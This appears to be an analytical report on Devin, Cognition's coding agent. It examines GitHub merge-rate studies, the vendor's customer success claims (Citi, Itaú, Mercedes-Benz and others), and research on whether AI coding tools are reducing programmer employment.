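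### How AIDev finds Devin's pull requests

Most research on Devin's everyday work uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li and colleagues built it with a separate search for each agent. Devin was the easiest to find because it opens pull requests from its own bot account. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they searched for branches (working copies of a project) whose names begin with the agent's name, and for Claude Code, they searched for its co-author label.

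All of these searches miss some work. Pull requests that Devin opens under an engineer's name appear in AIDev as human work. Cursor and Claude Code mostly ran on programmers' own computers, where much of their work left no trace that the searches could find. Li and colleagues advise against judging those two tools from GitHub data alone.

The first release contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, up to 22 June 2025. Devin had opened 24,893 of them. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a second release, which extended the cut-off to 1 August 2025 and roughly doubled the total to 932,791. Most studies use a subset of this release that has fuller records. It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

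### Merge rates for Devin and other agents

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used a larger snapshot that runs from December 2024 to October 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules.

| Agent | Pull requests | Repositories | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 35,521 | 1,918 | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 680 | 65.4% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 132 | 58.1% |
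| Devin | 6,172 | 336 | 55.1% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 689 | 52.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 23,496 | 3,791 | 50.8% |

The table does not support concluding that Codex wrote much better code than Devin, or that Devin was slightly better than Copilot.

Part of the problem is that Yu and colleagues count pull requests that are still open as not merged. The older figures from Li and colleagues, for repositories with more than 500 stars, show the effect most clearly because they list merged and rejected requests separately. The last two columns below are calculated from the merged and rejected figures.

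| Author | Merged | Rejected | Still open | Merged, as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

Devin is almost 11 points ahead of Copilot in the "Merged" column, which counts open requests as failures, and 4 points behind in the last column, which leaves them out. The order reverses because nearly a third of Copilot's requests were still open, while almost all of Devin's had been decided. Neither measure is entirely fair, since the first penalises an agent whose work is recent and the second favours an agent whose weak requests sit unanswered.

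Agents also open pull requests at different stages of the work. Yu and colleagues found that Copilot's requests without a co-author label had a merge rate of 13.2%, and that most of these requests were drafts with a single commit. An abandoned draft lowers Copilot's merge rate, but if a developer runs an agent locally and deletes a result they dislike, there is no pull request to count against the agent.

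### Tasks, dates and repositories

Easier work explains a small part of Codex's lead over Devin. In the data from Li and colleagues, documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 12% of Devin's, and maintainers accepted 89% of Codex's documentation. If documentation had made up the same share of Codex's requests as of Devin's, and Codex's success rate on other work had stayed the same, its merge rate would have been about 62.5% instead of 65.3%, a difference of roughly 3 of the 16 percentage points between them.

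The data also cover different periods. The collection of Devin's pull requests starts on 24 December 2024, while Codex's starts on 16 May 2025, when agents could already use better models. Devin's average therefore includes several months of earlier work. Its record on security changes gives an idea of the effect. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 42% of Devin's security-related pull requests closed in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 52% over the whole period.

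The choice of repository may affect merge rates most. Suppose one project merges 90% of pull requests and another merges 40%, whichever agent sends them. An agent that sends 80 requests to the first project and 20 to the second gets a merge rate of 80%. An equally good agent that sends 20 to the first and 80 to the second gets 50%.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied 392 real-world repositories with at least ten agent requests each. About two-fifths of the variation in how long a request took to close lay between repositories, after adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the repository's popularity, language, age and size. Russo then compared 10,623 agent requests with 36,102 human ones in 280 of the same repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agent requests as for human ones in time to closure,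 and 2.39 times as large in rejection.

A fair ranking would compare agents within the same repositories, but 285 of the 392 repositories had received requests from only one agent. Russo did not attempt one. Requests are also spread very unevenly across repositories. Siddiq and colleagues report that a single repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 requests in the widely used subset. Only Codex opened that many in total, so most of them were probably Codex's, and one project's habits may strongly affect Codex's merge rate.

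Yu and colleagues found that maintainers merged 56.2% of Devin's pull requests with a co-author label and 29.4% of those without one. Most of that gap came from differences between repositories, so it is weak evidence that human co-authors improved the work. When the researchers compared requests within the same repository, the gap fell from 27 points to 3, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

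A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears. In Russo's data, more than half of the merged agent requests were merged within six minutes of opening. About 10% of agent requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 3% of human ones. Developers may have already checked some of that work elsewhere. Devin's accepted requests took longer than Codex's in the data from Li and colleagues, with a median of 2.2 hours compared with 0.3 hours. Russo could not identify who had launched 81% of Devin's requests, so it is unclear how often the person who asked for a change also approved it.

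### Why maintainers reject Devin's pull requests

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) began with 9,799 closed pull requests from AIDev that people had commented on, in repositories with at least 500 stars. They sampled 717 merged and rejected requests. Two researchers independently read each request and its discussion and classified the reasons for the decision.

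Of Devin's 153 rejected requests in the sample, 37 contained a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 69 were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because someone had already made the change, the request was only a trial, or nobody had followed it up. The remaining 47 had no visible reason. For Codex, clear failures made up 54 of 113 rejections, about twice Devin's share.

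These shares change the comparison between the two agents. In the larger set, maintainers rejected 46.4% of Devin's requests and 29.0% of Codex's. If the sample is representative, the proportion of all requests that failed because of an identifiable fault in the work is:

Devin: 46.4% × 24.2% ≈ 11%

Codex: 29.0% × 47.8% ≈ 14%

Also counting every unexplained rejection as a fault raises the figures to about 25% and 24%. The two agents' figures were close under either count, although their merge rates in this set were 54% and 71%.

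The workflow category may include some of Devin's poor solutions. A maintainer who sees a poor solution might ignore it until it goes stale, or ask someone else to write a better one, and the researchers would then see inactivity or a duplicate. So 11% is best read as a minimum.

Devin's merged pull requests needed more help from reviewers than Codex's. Of Devin's 107 merged pull requests, reviewers asked for changes that Devin then made in 14 and added their own commits in 11. Only 1 of Codex's 167 involved either kind of help. Peralta and colleagues suggest that Devin worked more often in projects with strict review. That would explain both the extra help and the extra workflow rejections, but so would less complete first attempts by Devin.

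### Security changes

Siddiq and colleagues searched the 33,596 pull requests for security work. They found 2,598 candidates by keyword and kept 1,293 after reading them. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security requests that had closed, compared with 77.3% of the others. The gap was much smaller for human developers in many of the same repositories, with 79.2% of security requests merged and 83.5% of others.

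The researchers read this mainly as extra caution towards agents, but two other factors explain much of it. Security requests tended to have long descriptions, which the researchers used as a measure of size. Among requests with short or medium descriptions, maintainers accepted security work as often as other work. A gap of about 7 percentage points remained only among the third with the longest descriptions. The mix of agents also differed. Codex, which has a high merge rate, opened about two-thirds of the other requests but less than a quarter of the security ones, so the security average would be lower even if each agent had the same merge rate for both kinds of request.

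Devin's merge rate was 52.1% for security pull requests and 55.8% for its others. Devin made only about 370 security pull requests, so the difference could be due to chance. They took a median of 23.8 hours to close, 16 hours longer than Devin's other pull requests. That was the largest increase for any agent. Claude Code's security pull requests took 3.4 hours longer than its others.

The study is evidence of how people treated Devin's security work in 2025, before Cognition released its dedicated security products. None of these figures measures whether the code was secure. A maintainer can merge a change that introduces a weakness nobody notices, or reject a sound one because it is too long to review.

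### How far the evidence reaches

The main limit of all the AIDev studies is the age of their data, which end in October 2025 at the latest and in summer 2025 for several studies. Cognition's run-rate revenue has grown about ninefold since July 2025, counting Windsurf in both figures, and Devin has moved to newer models. The 6,172 requests in the latest study are also a small part of Devin's public work, equal to about 4% of Amplifying's count.

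The studies also exclude private code, which is mostly what Cognition's corporate customers give Devin. Merge rates there could well be higher, because an engineer who asks for a change usually wants it and often reviews it. Fewer pull requests should therefore be rejected as duplicates or go unanswered. Old and poorly documented company systems could lower the rate. Russo warns against extending the findings to closed industrial projects or later versions of the agents.

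Devin completed 15% of Answer.AI's tasks, while maintainers merged around half of its pull requests within the same year. The merge rate is higher partly because it leaves out tasks that never reach a pull request. If users give Devin 100 tasks, abandon 40 before a pull request exists and merge 33 of the other 60, the merge rate is 55% but Devin has completed only 33% of the tasks. Regular users also learn to avoid the kinds of tasks that fail, whereas the testers deliberately tried a wide range. Devin probably also improved during 2025.

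Benchmark scores and merge rates also differed widely in mid-2025. Li and colleagues contrasted the 70% that leading systems scored on SWE-bench Verified with acceptance rates between 35% and 64% for the three most active agents, including 49% for Devin. METR's finding explains much of this gap. If maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass, an agent that scores 70% would produce mergeable work on about 35% of tasks before any revision. Reviewer feedback can raise that share, and the workflow rejections that Peralta and colleagues found can lower it, so the two measures can differ even for the same agent.

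Results from tests and observation are more consistent on task difficulty. The Liquid AI engineer saw Devin fail as tasks became slightly more complex, and model scores on FrontierCode fall steeply from the easiest tasks to the hardest. In the public data, maintainers merged about 84% of agents' non-security pull requests with short or medium descriptions and 60% of those with long ones. Part of this difference comes from the mix of agents, because Codex tends to write short descriptions and maintainers merge most of its pull requests.

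## What customers report

Most evidence about Devin's work on the private systems of banks, carmakers and government agencies comes from customer stories that Cognition chose and published. These stories show that large, regulated organisations pay for Devin and use it on systems they depend on. They are much weaker evidence of how much time or money Devin saves, because a company that tried it and gave up is unlikely to appear in Cognition's marketing.

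### Mercedes-Benz

In a May post, Cognition wrote that Mercedes-Benz had cut "an eight-month legacy modernization project down to eight days". Legacy modernisation means moving old software to newer languages or systems. The post has only that one sentence on the project and doesn't identify the software.

Eight months is about 243 days, so a project finished in eight calendar days went about 30 times faster. If the eight days were working days, the project went about 22 times faster, because eight months has about 174 working days. Both figures measure elapsed time, which can fall by much more or much less than the labour does.

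Cognition's sentence doesn't show how much labour Devin saved, because it omits how many hours engineers worked with either method. If two engineers would have spent half their time on the project for eight months, they would have worked about 1,390 hours between them. Six engineers working full-time for eight days to direct Devin and check its code would have worked 384 hours, a saving of less than fourfold. But if the old method needed ten full-time engineers and one person supervised Devin, the saving would be more than 200-fold. The sentence also omits how many Devins ran at once and what they cost.

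Cognition doesn't specify whether eight months was a plan or the time a similar project had taken. A plan may include months of waiting for engineers to become free, and an agent that starts at once removes that wait even if it works no more efficiently than they do. An estimate and a result may also cover different amounts of work. Cognition's *How The Citation Group Measures Engineering ROI with Devin* describes a compliance company that had estimated three months for a migration and reached a working prototype in two weeks. That sixfold difference compares an estimate for the whole migration with the time taken to build a prototype, which usually needs more work before anyone can rely on it.

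### Itaú

Cognition also wrote in May that Itaú, Latin America's largest bank, fixes 70% of security vulnerabilities automatically with Devin. According to Cognition's product page for its security tools, when one of the bank's scanning programs flags a weakness, Devin analyses it and writes a fix. An engineer then reviews the patch, so approval is still manual.

The 70% figure covers only weaknesses that the scanners find. If the bank's software contained 1,000 real weaknesses and the scanners found 600, fixing 70% of those would remove 420, or 42% of the total. A Cognition post on X, reproduced by the Chinese-language site traeai, applies the same 70% to the bank's backlog of findings, but clearing most of a backlog once is different from fixing most new findings as they arrive. The figure also gives trivial and dangerous faults equal weight.

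According to Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale*, Itaú also used Devin to update its systems when new rules required them to accept letters as well as digits in company tax numbers. The change affected hundreds of thousands of files in more than 300,000 repositories, some of them in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still use.

Cognition (2026) explains why COBOL is hard for agents. In a modern language, a programmer can define a tax number once and use that definition everywhere. COBOL programs pass data to each other as blocks of memory in which each item has a fixed position, and two programs can use different names for the same item. An agent has to trace the number from program to program before it can safely change anything. Cognition says people had considered automating this work at Itaú infeasible, and that Devin made it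 possible across all the bank's applications. One team moved 800 database objects to a new system five times faster.

The results for the whole bank are much smaller. Cognition reports that Itaú completed 20–30% more work and that cycle time, the time a piece of work takes from start to finish, fell by 10–15%. The fivefold and 10–15% figures can both be true. If a share *s* of the work becomes five times faster and the rest stays the same, total time falls by:

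*s* × (1 − 1/5) = 0.8*s*

A fivefold gain on only about 12–19% of the work would therefore be enough to produce a fall of 10–15%. The bank-wide figures are a better guide to what a large customer can expect, because they include the work that Devin didn't speed up. They are also close to the 21% increase in completed tasks that Faros AI found among teams using AI heavily in 2025. But they come from comparing Itaú with its own past, so other changes at the bank could account for part of the gain.

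### Citi

Citi is the most important case because its chief executive has discussed the results with investors. Citing the transcript of Citi's third-quarter earnings call, Cognition wrote in December that the bank had deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers, "driving 30% savings" in technology vendor spending and a return of more than 20 times the cost.

EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on that call that technology-vendor spending was down 30% from a year earlier and that the initiative was helping Citi keep more work inside the company. Her statement supports the 30% figure and deserves more weight than an ordinary testimonial, since executives can face legal action if they mislead investors. But in this account Fraser doesn't credit Devin with the whole decline, whereas Cognition does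 by using the word "driving".

Vendor spending can also fall because a bank ends projects, negotiates lower prices or hires its own engineers. In *Citi AI Summit 2026*, Purushotham (2026), who heads Citi's venture investment arm, describes AI at the bank as part of a broader business transformation, which makes it hard to credit a saving to any one tool.

Vendor spending can also fall by more than total costs. Suppose Citi moves a $30 million project from a contractor to its own staff, who cost $20 million, and pays $1.5 million for Devin. Vendor spending falls by 20 times the price of Devin, but after paying its own staff, the bank saves only $10 million, less than seven times the price.

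The published figures about Citi come from several people and measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% lower vendor spending | Fraser, according to EconoTimes | All technology vendors, compared with a year earlier |
| 30–40% faster product launches | EconoTimes | Launches built with Devin, compared with earlier ones |
| Return of over 20 times | Cognition | Citi's use of Devin |
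| $1.5 billion saved in 2026 | Wu, according to EconoTimes | A projection, not a saving that Citi has reported |
| 100,000 hours of capacity a week | Citi | AI tools for 30,000 developers |

Wu's projection is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If the $1.5 billion is the same 30% cut in vendor spending, Citi must have been paying vendors $5 billion a year. EconoTimes puts the bank's annual spending on technology advances at about $2 billion, and 30% of that is only $600 million. Wu may be using a wider definition of vendor spending, but the article doesn't give one.

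The return claimed for Citi is also unusually high even by the figures Cognition reports. Wu said that customers' analyses generally put the return at 6 to 15 times spending, with an average of about 12. These figures are unaudited, so a reasonable starting estimate for a prospective Devin customer is 12 times spending at most.

The 100,000 hours a week in the table's last row comes from Citi's *A stronger bank, built to perform*. Divided among 30,000 developers, that is about 3.3 hours each, or 8% of a 40-hour week, which is useful but far from transformative. The figure covers AI tools as a group and may predate much of the Devin deployment, so it isn't evidence for or against the return that Cognition claims.

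Cognition's *Financial Services* page links to an American Banker report that Citi was rolling out Devin to 40,000 developers, nearly three times the 14,000 in the December post. The larger number probably covers everyone who was due to get access, but neither number measures how many engineers use Devin regularly.

### Gap

In the same December post, Cognition wrote that the clothing retailer Gap had "recovered millions in sales" that it would have lost to downtime. Gap had been using Devin for less than three months. An agent could plausibly help by finding the cause of a failure before an engineer starts investigating, but Cognition didn't explain in the post what Devin did.

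A figure like this depends on a guess about what would have happened without Devin. In an invented example, a website sells $10 million of clothes a day, or about $7,000 a minute. If Devin ends a failure that would have lasted another five hours, it appears to save $2.1 million. If engineers would have fixed the fault within an hour anyway, the figure drops to about $420,000, and if half the shoppers would also have come back later, it drops to $210,000. Reasonable assumptions can therefore change the answer tenfold. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost sales, since the shop has to pay for the clothes it sells.

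### Smaller cases with more detail

Some less famous customers provide better evidence. Cognition's *How Evinova accelerates regulated software delivery with Devin* describes a trial at a health technology company that wanted to move an old product to newer software. Moving each component had taken about five days of an engineer's focused time. The team planned to move one component as a test. Devin finished three in about a day and a half, changing 58 files and asking an engineer for help nine times.

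The fifteen days are an engineer's labour and the one and a half days are Devin's running time, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't measure the labour saved. If each request for help took half an hour and an engineer spent a day checking each component, people would have worked about three and a half days. The gain in labour would then be roughly fourfold, which is still very good. The Evinova account is more useful than the Mercedes-Benz one because it includes a baseline in working time and the number of times Devin needed help.

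The title of Cognition's case study on the payments company EBANX gives a figure of 92% of merged pull requests, so at least one customer seems to have reached a share as high as Cognition's own 89%. EBANX's share partly reflects a management decision, because the trial began when an executive told an experienced engineer, Marlon Brandão de Sousa, to stop writing code by hand and report on whether Devin helped.

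Wray, an employee at the Citation Group, said that results "became consistent" once the team gave Devin structured specifications, which suggests that they weren't before. The team also had to write clear acceptance criteria for each task. A comparison of coding speed alone would not include the time spent on this preparation.

### Consultancies and government bodies

Cognition also sells to systems integrators, the consultancies that build and maintain software for other companies. In May it named Infosys and Cognizant, which it said had "embedded Devin into how they deliver work". It gave no numbers for either company. Cognition therefore sells both to firms that do software work for others and to Citi, which uses Devin for work the bank once bought from outside firms.

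A consultancy's account of Devin can be less independent than a bank's. Cognition's *From Writing Code to Designing Systems* reports that the consultancy AHEAD made its engineering 8 to 40 times faster. AHEAD's chief technology officer, Eric Kaplan, calls Devin "the keystone" of a service the firm sells, which includes advising clients on AI tools, training their engineers and measuring the returns. AHEAD has technical knowledge that most customers lack, but it also earns money when clients believe the results. Whether those clients benefit depends partly on the contract, because a consultancy that charges a fixed price can keep the savings from faster work.

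The US government customers Cognition named were the Army and Navy in its May post, and NASA and the Navy in its December post. Both lists are selections, so the Army's absence in December means little. Neither post describes what these organisations use Devin for, how much they pay or what they have achieved with it, so a listed customer could have anything from a small trial to a contract covering thousands of engineers. Cognition has invested in this market, and says it opened an office in Washington in the year before September 2026.

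### From case reports to measurements

Reports on coding agents in general are less positive than these case studies. *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (Gross, 2026) cites a McKinsey finding that most businesses are overrunning their AI budgets as software teams rely more on automated coding. *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that companies mostly use AI to write code faster and have not yet raised productivity in software development as a whole. These findings are not specific to Devin, but they make it risky to assume that a fast migration is typical of a customer's experience.

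A large customer could measure Devin's effect properly. Suppose a bank has 200 similar programs to move to a newer language. An informative trial would have these parts:

- **A baseline set beforehand.** The bank estimates the hours for each program before anyone knows which method it will use.
- **A comparison group.** It picks 100 programs at random for Devin, and engineers move the others in the usual way.
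- **A count of failures.** Programs that Devin starts and abandons stay in the results.
- **The total cost.** This includes Devin's fees and the hours people spend on instructions, corrections and review.
- **Later defects.** The bank counts the faults that appear in both groups over the next six months.

The cost should also include Cognition's help. In its *Security Vulnerability Remediation Program*, Cognition's engineers join the customer's team to set up Devin and clear a backlog. If five of them spend a month at a bank, part of the result comes from their work, and another customer might not get the same result from the software alone.

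Cognition's posts include none of these five things for Mercedes-Benz or Gap. The baseline for Citi is the previous year's vendor spending, which covers far more than Devin's work. The Evinova example comes closest to including all five, with a historical baseline and a count of requests for help, but three components are too few to show how often Devin fails.

If 14,000 of Citi's engineers have Devin and at least as many don't, the bank could compare the two groups' delivery times, costs and defects. The first engineers to get Devin may have been more enthusiastic or had more suitable work, so Citi would also have to compare each group with its own earlier record.

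## Whether Devin replaces programmers

Wu's statement that Devin is not meant to replace programmers describes Cognition's intention. Cognition does not control how customers use Devin or what happens to programmers' jobs overall. US data show no general collapse in programmers' employment, but far fewer young programmers have jobs than in 2022. Researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI caused, and Devin has probably contributed little to it so far.

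### What Wu predicts

Wu explained the prediction most fully in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison asked when Cognition would hire its last engineer. Wu gave no date, but guessed that in two to four years "we stop using code as the main interface". He expected that engineers would still decide how a product works and how it stores its data, but would rarely look at the code. Even so, he expected "way more software engineers, not fewer".

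Wu argues that the main part of a programmer's job is making decisions, such as what a program should do when an account balance falls below zero, but that engineers spend 80 or 90% of their time on routine work, which Devin would take over. Lenny's Newsletter summarises this as a change from "bricklayers" to "architects", and Cognition repeated the architect comparison in its September 2026 funding post. Lonsdale calls the expected result "software abundance", in which imagination is the only limit on what people build.

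Whether the prediction comes true depends partly on who counts as an engineer. Wu said the job would become "just instructing your computer and telling your computer what to do". By that definition, a shop owner who asks an agent for a stock-tracking program might count as an engineer, though employment statistics would still list them as a shop owner. Wu could therefore be right even if fewer people earned their living as programmers.

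Cognition also has a commercial interest in the prediction, because engineers are more likely to adopt a tool that they don't expect to replace them. The interviewers had interests too. Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, an edited version of the podcast, lists Cognition as a user of Stripe's payment and billing products. Lenny's Newsletter discloses that its host may invest in the companies discussed, and Lonsdale's firm, 8VC, co-led the May round. These interests don't make Wu wrong, but the interviews are evidence of Cognition's position, not of what will happen to jobs.

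Alarming predictions can also be profitable. Pallás points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that some companies become more valuable when AI looks more powerful.

### How much demand would have to grow

Wu's argument for more jobs relies on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because cheaper power made engines worth buying for many new purposes. Wu thinks the same will happen with software because "we really never seem to run out of demand", and cites the many outdated and buggy websites of banks, shops and healthcare companies.

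More software doesn't necessarily mean more engineers, though. The number of engineers needed changes by:

growth in demand for software work ÷ growth in output per engineer

If each engineer produces three times as much, the effect on a workforce of 100 is:

| Demand for software work | Engineers needed |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 67 |
| Triples | 100 |
| Quadruples | 133 |

Lower prices would have to create much of that extra demand, and prices may fall by less than engineers' productivity rises. Suppose a piece of software costs $100 to produce, with half going to engineers' pay and half to other costs such as design, computers and sales. If output per engineer triples, engineers' pay per piece falls to about $17 and the total cost to $67, before the agent's fees. If customers keep spending the same amount, they buy 50% more software, and producing it takes half as many engineers. To keep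 all the engineers employed, customers would have to double their total spending on software.

The effect on jobs also depends on how quickly output per engineer rises. If it triples over ten years, demand for software has to grow by about 12% a year to preserve the number of programming jobs, compared with 44% a year if it triples in three. Even if Wu is right about the long run, programmers could lose jobs in the meantime.

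In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code will lead to much more software but expects fewer developers. Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, argues that many companies lack good ideas rather than engineers. A company with only five features worth building gains little from being able to build fifteen. Cognition claims instead that even ambitious and well-resourced teams leave products unbuilt because engineering time is finite. Both could be right about different companies. A bank with thousands of old programs to update has plenty of work for agents even if it never thinks of a new product.

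Schmidt also argues that people who would never have hired a developer will build much of the new software themselves. The examples are a restaurant owner, a coach and a teacher, as well as Schmidt's own newsletter tool and client-management program. This is the most serious objection to Wu's argument, because demand for software could grow greatly without creating work for engineers. But someone may still have to keep these programs secure and working, and Schmidt expects companies to keep a small group of specialists for this. Schmidt's evidence is mostly anecdotal, including a freelancer who handles six projects at once, so it supports the account of how developers could lose work but not the conclusion that their numbers will fall.

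### What customers do with the time saved

On Cheeky Pint, Wu said customers measure gains of 8 to 15 times on many large migrations. At a gain of 12 times, a job that needed twelve engineers for a year would need one engineer for a year. With that same gain, the customer could either move the other eleven to projects it had postponed or cut their jobs.

Devin's customers can also cause job cuts at other companies. Citi has reduced its spending on technology vendors and kept more work in-house, so some of the programmers affected may work for its contractors. A study of Citi's own staff would not count them. Products such as Devin Bots could give customers more options, since they handle ongoing maintenance as well as single tasks.

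Amjad Masad, the CEO of Replit, a competitor of Cognition that also sells a coding agent, is more open about layoffs. In Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, he predicted more jobs overall because there would be more companies, but added that "companies will get smaller, and they will do layoffs". He expects Replit itself to employ more people in three years. Replit has also cancelled or reduced most of its contracts for analytics software after its employees built replacements, which could lead to job losses at the suppliers.

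Cognition's published customer stories focus on time and money saved, and don't give the number of engineers a customer had before and after adopting Devin. The available evidence on jobs therefore covers AI tools in general or the whole labour market.

### Trials of AI tools

METR ran two randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because the assignment was random, a difference in speed between the two sets of tasks is unlikely to be due to one set being easier.

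In the first trial, which covered February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, although they had expected to save time. The confidence interval, the range of effects consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

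| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% time saving would let a developer finish about 1.2 times as many tasks in the same period. A 38% saving, the most favourable end of that group's range, would allow 1.6 times as many, well short of a threefold gain.

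But METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. AI cuts the total time by 45%, from 80 hours to 44. If the developer holds back the last two tasks, the trial would show no reduction.

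METR also had trouble measuring how long work took when developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. Devin users normally work this way, so such a trial would be a poor test of a cloud agent. METR concluded that developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. Neither trial measured the effect of AI on programming jobs.

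### Young workers in payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs. Its August revision uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026, and its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

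They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers'. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Software developers are in the most exposed group, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows the same pattern for them, with large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest ones in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. The youngest developers are also the ones whose work Devin was supposed to resemble most, since Wu called it a "junior engineer" in 2025.

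The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate. A company can therefore truthfully say it has replaced none of its programmers, even if it has stopped recruiting graduates.

Critics have suggested several other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, remote work may make companies less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted education. The researchers tested these by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, with and without adjustments:

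| Adjustment | Employment gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure, although the measure relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Education explains much more. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach.

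The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some of the later fall was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' relative employment fell by about 30 points from its 2020 peak, 13 points back to its level before the pandemic boom and another 17 below it.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. From 2022 to 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national census survey, where it could have been due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and comes partly from revisions to the survey. The researchers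 describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

A tax change is another possible cause of the decline in software jobs. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the tax change can't explain the whole pattern, though it could explain part of the decline among programmers.

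Devin is unlikely to have caused much of the shortfall. By the same measure, the shortfall had already reached 15% in July 2025, when Devin's annualised revenue was only around $73 million. If AI caused that early shortfall, other products must have caused most of it. Devin could have contributed more to the increase from 15% to 19%, but so could every other coding agent that improved over the same year.

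### Employment figures and job postings

Broader figures don't show mass unemployment among programmers. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000 a year. The figures predate the big improvement in coding agents during the winter of 2025–26. Average pay can also rise because companies hire fewer beginners, who earn less.

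The newest official job figures are too broad to show much about whether Devin replaces programmers. Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs and that unemployment fell to 4%. A weak month for the whole economy could have many causes, and a change in programmers' employment would hardly affect the total.

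Job postings for programmers have partly recovered, mainly in senior roles. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software postings had grown by almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while total postings fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. The recovery started from such a low level that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* still stood at 72 on 1 May 2026, compared with 100 in February 2020. Pallás notes that software postings peaked before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT and the coding agents that followed it can't have started the decline.

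By November the recovery seemed to have stalled at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that their open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year. This count covers technology companies worldwide, while Indeed's covers US employers of all kinds, so the two can differ and both be right.

Actual hiring looks weaker than the postings. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky attributes this to good engineers getting harder to recruit. Another possibility is that employers advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this as a weakness of posting data, since AI makes adverts easier to write.

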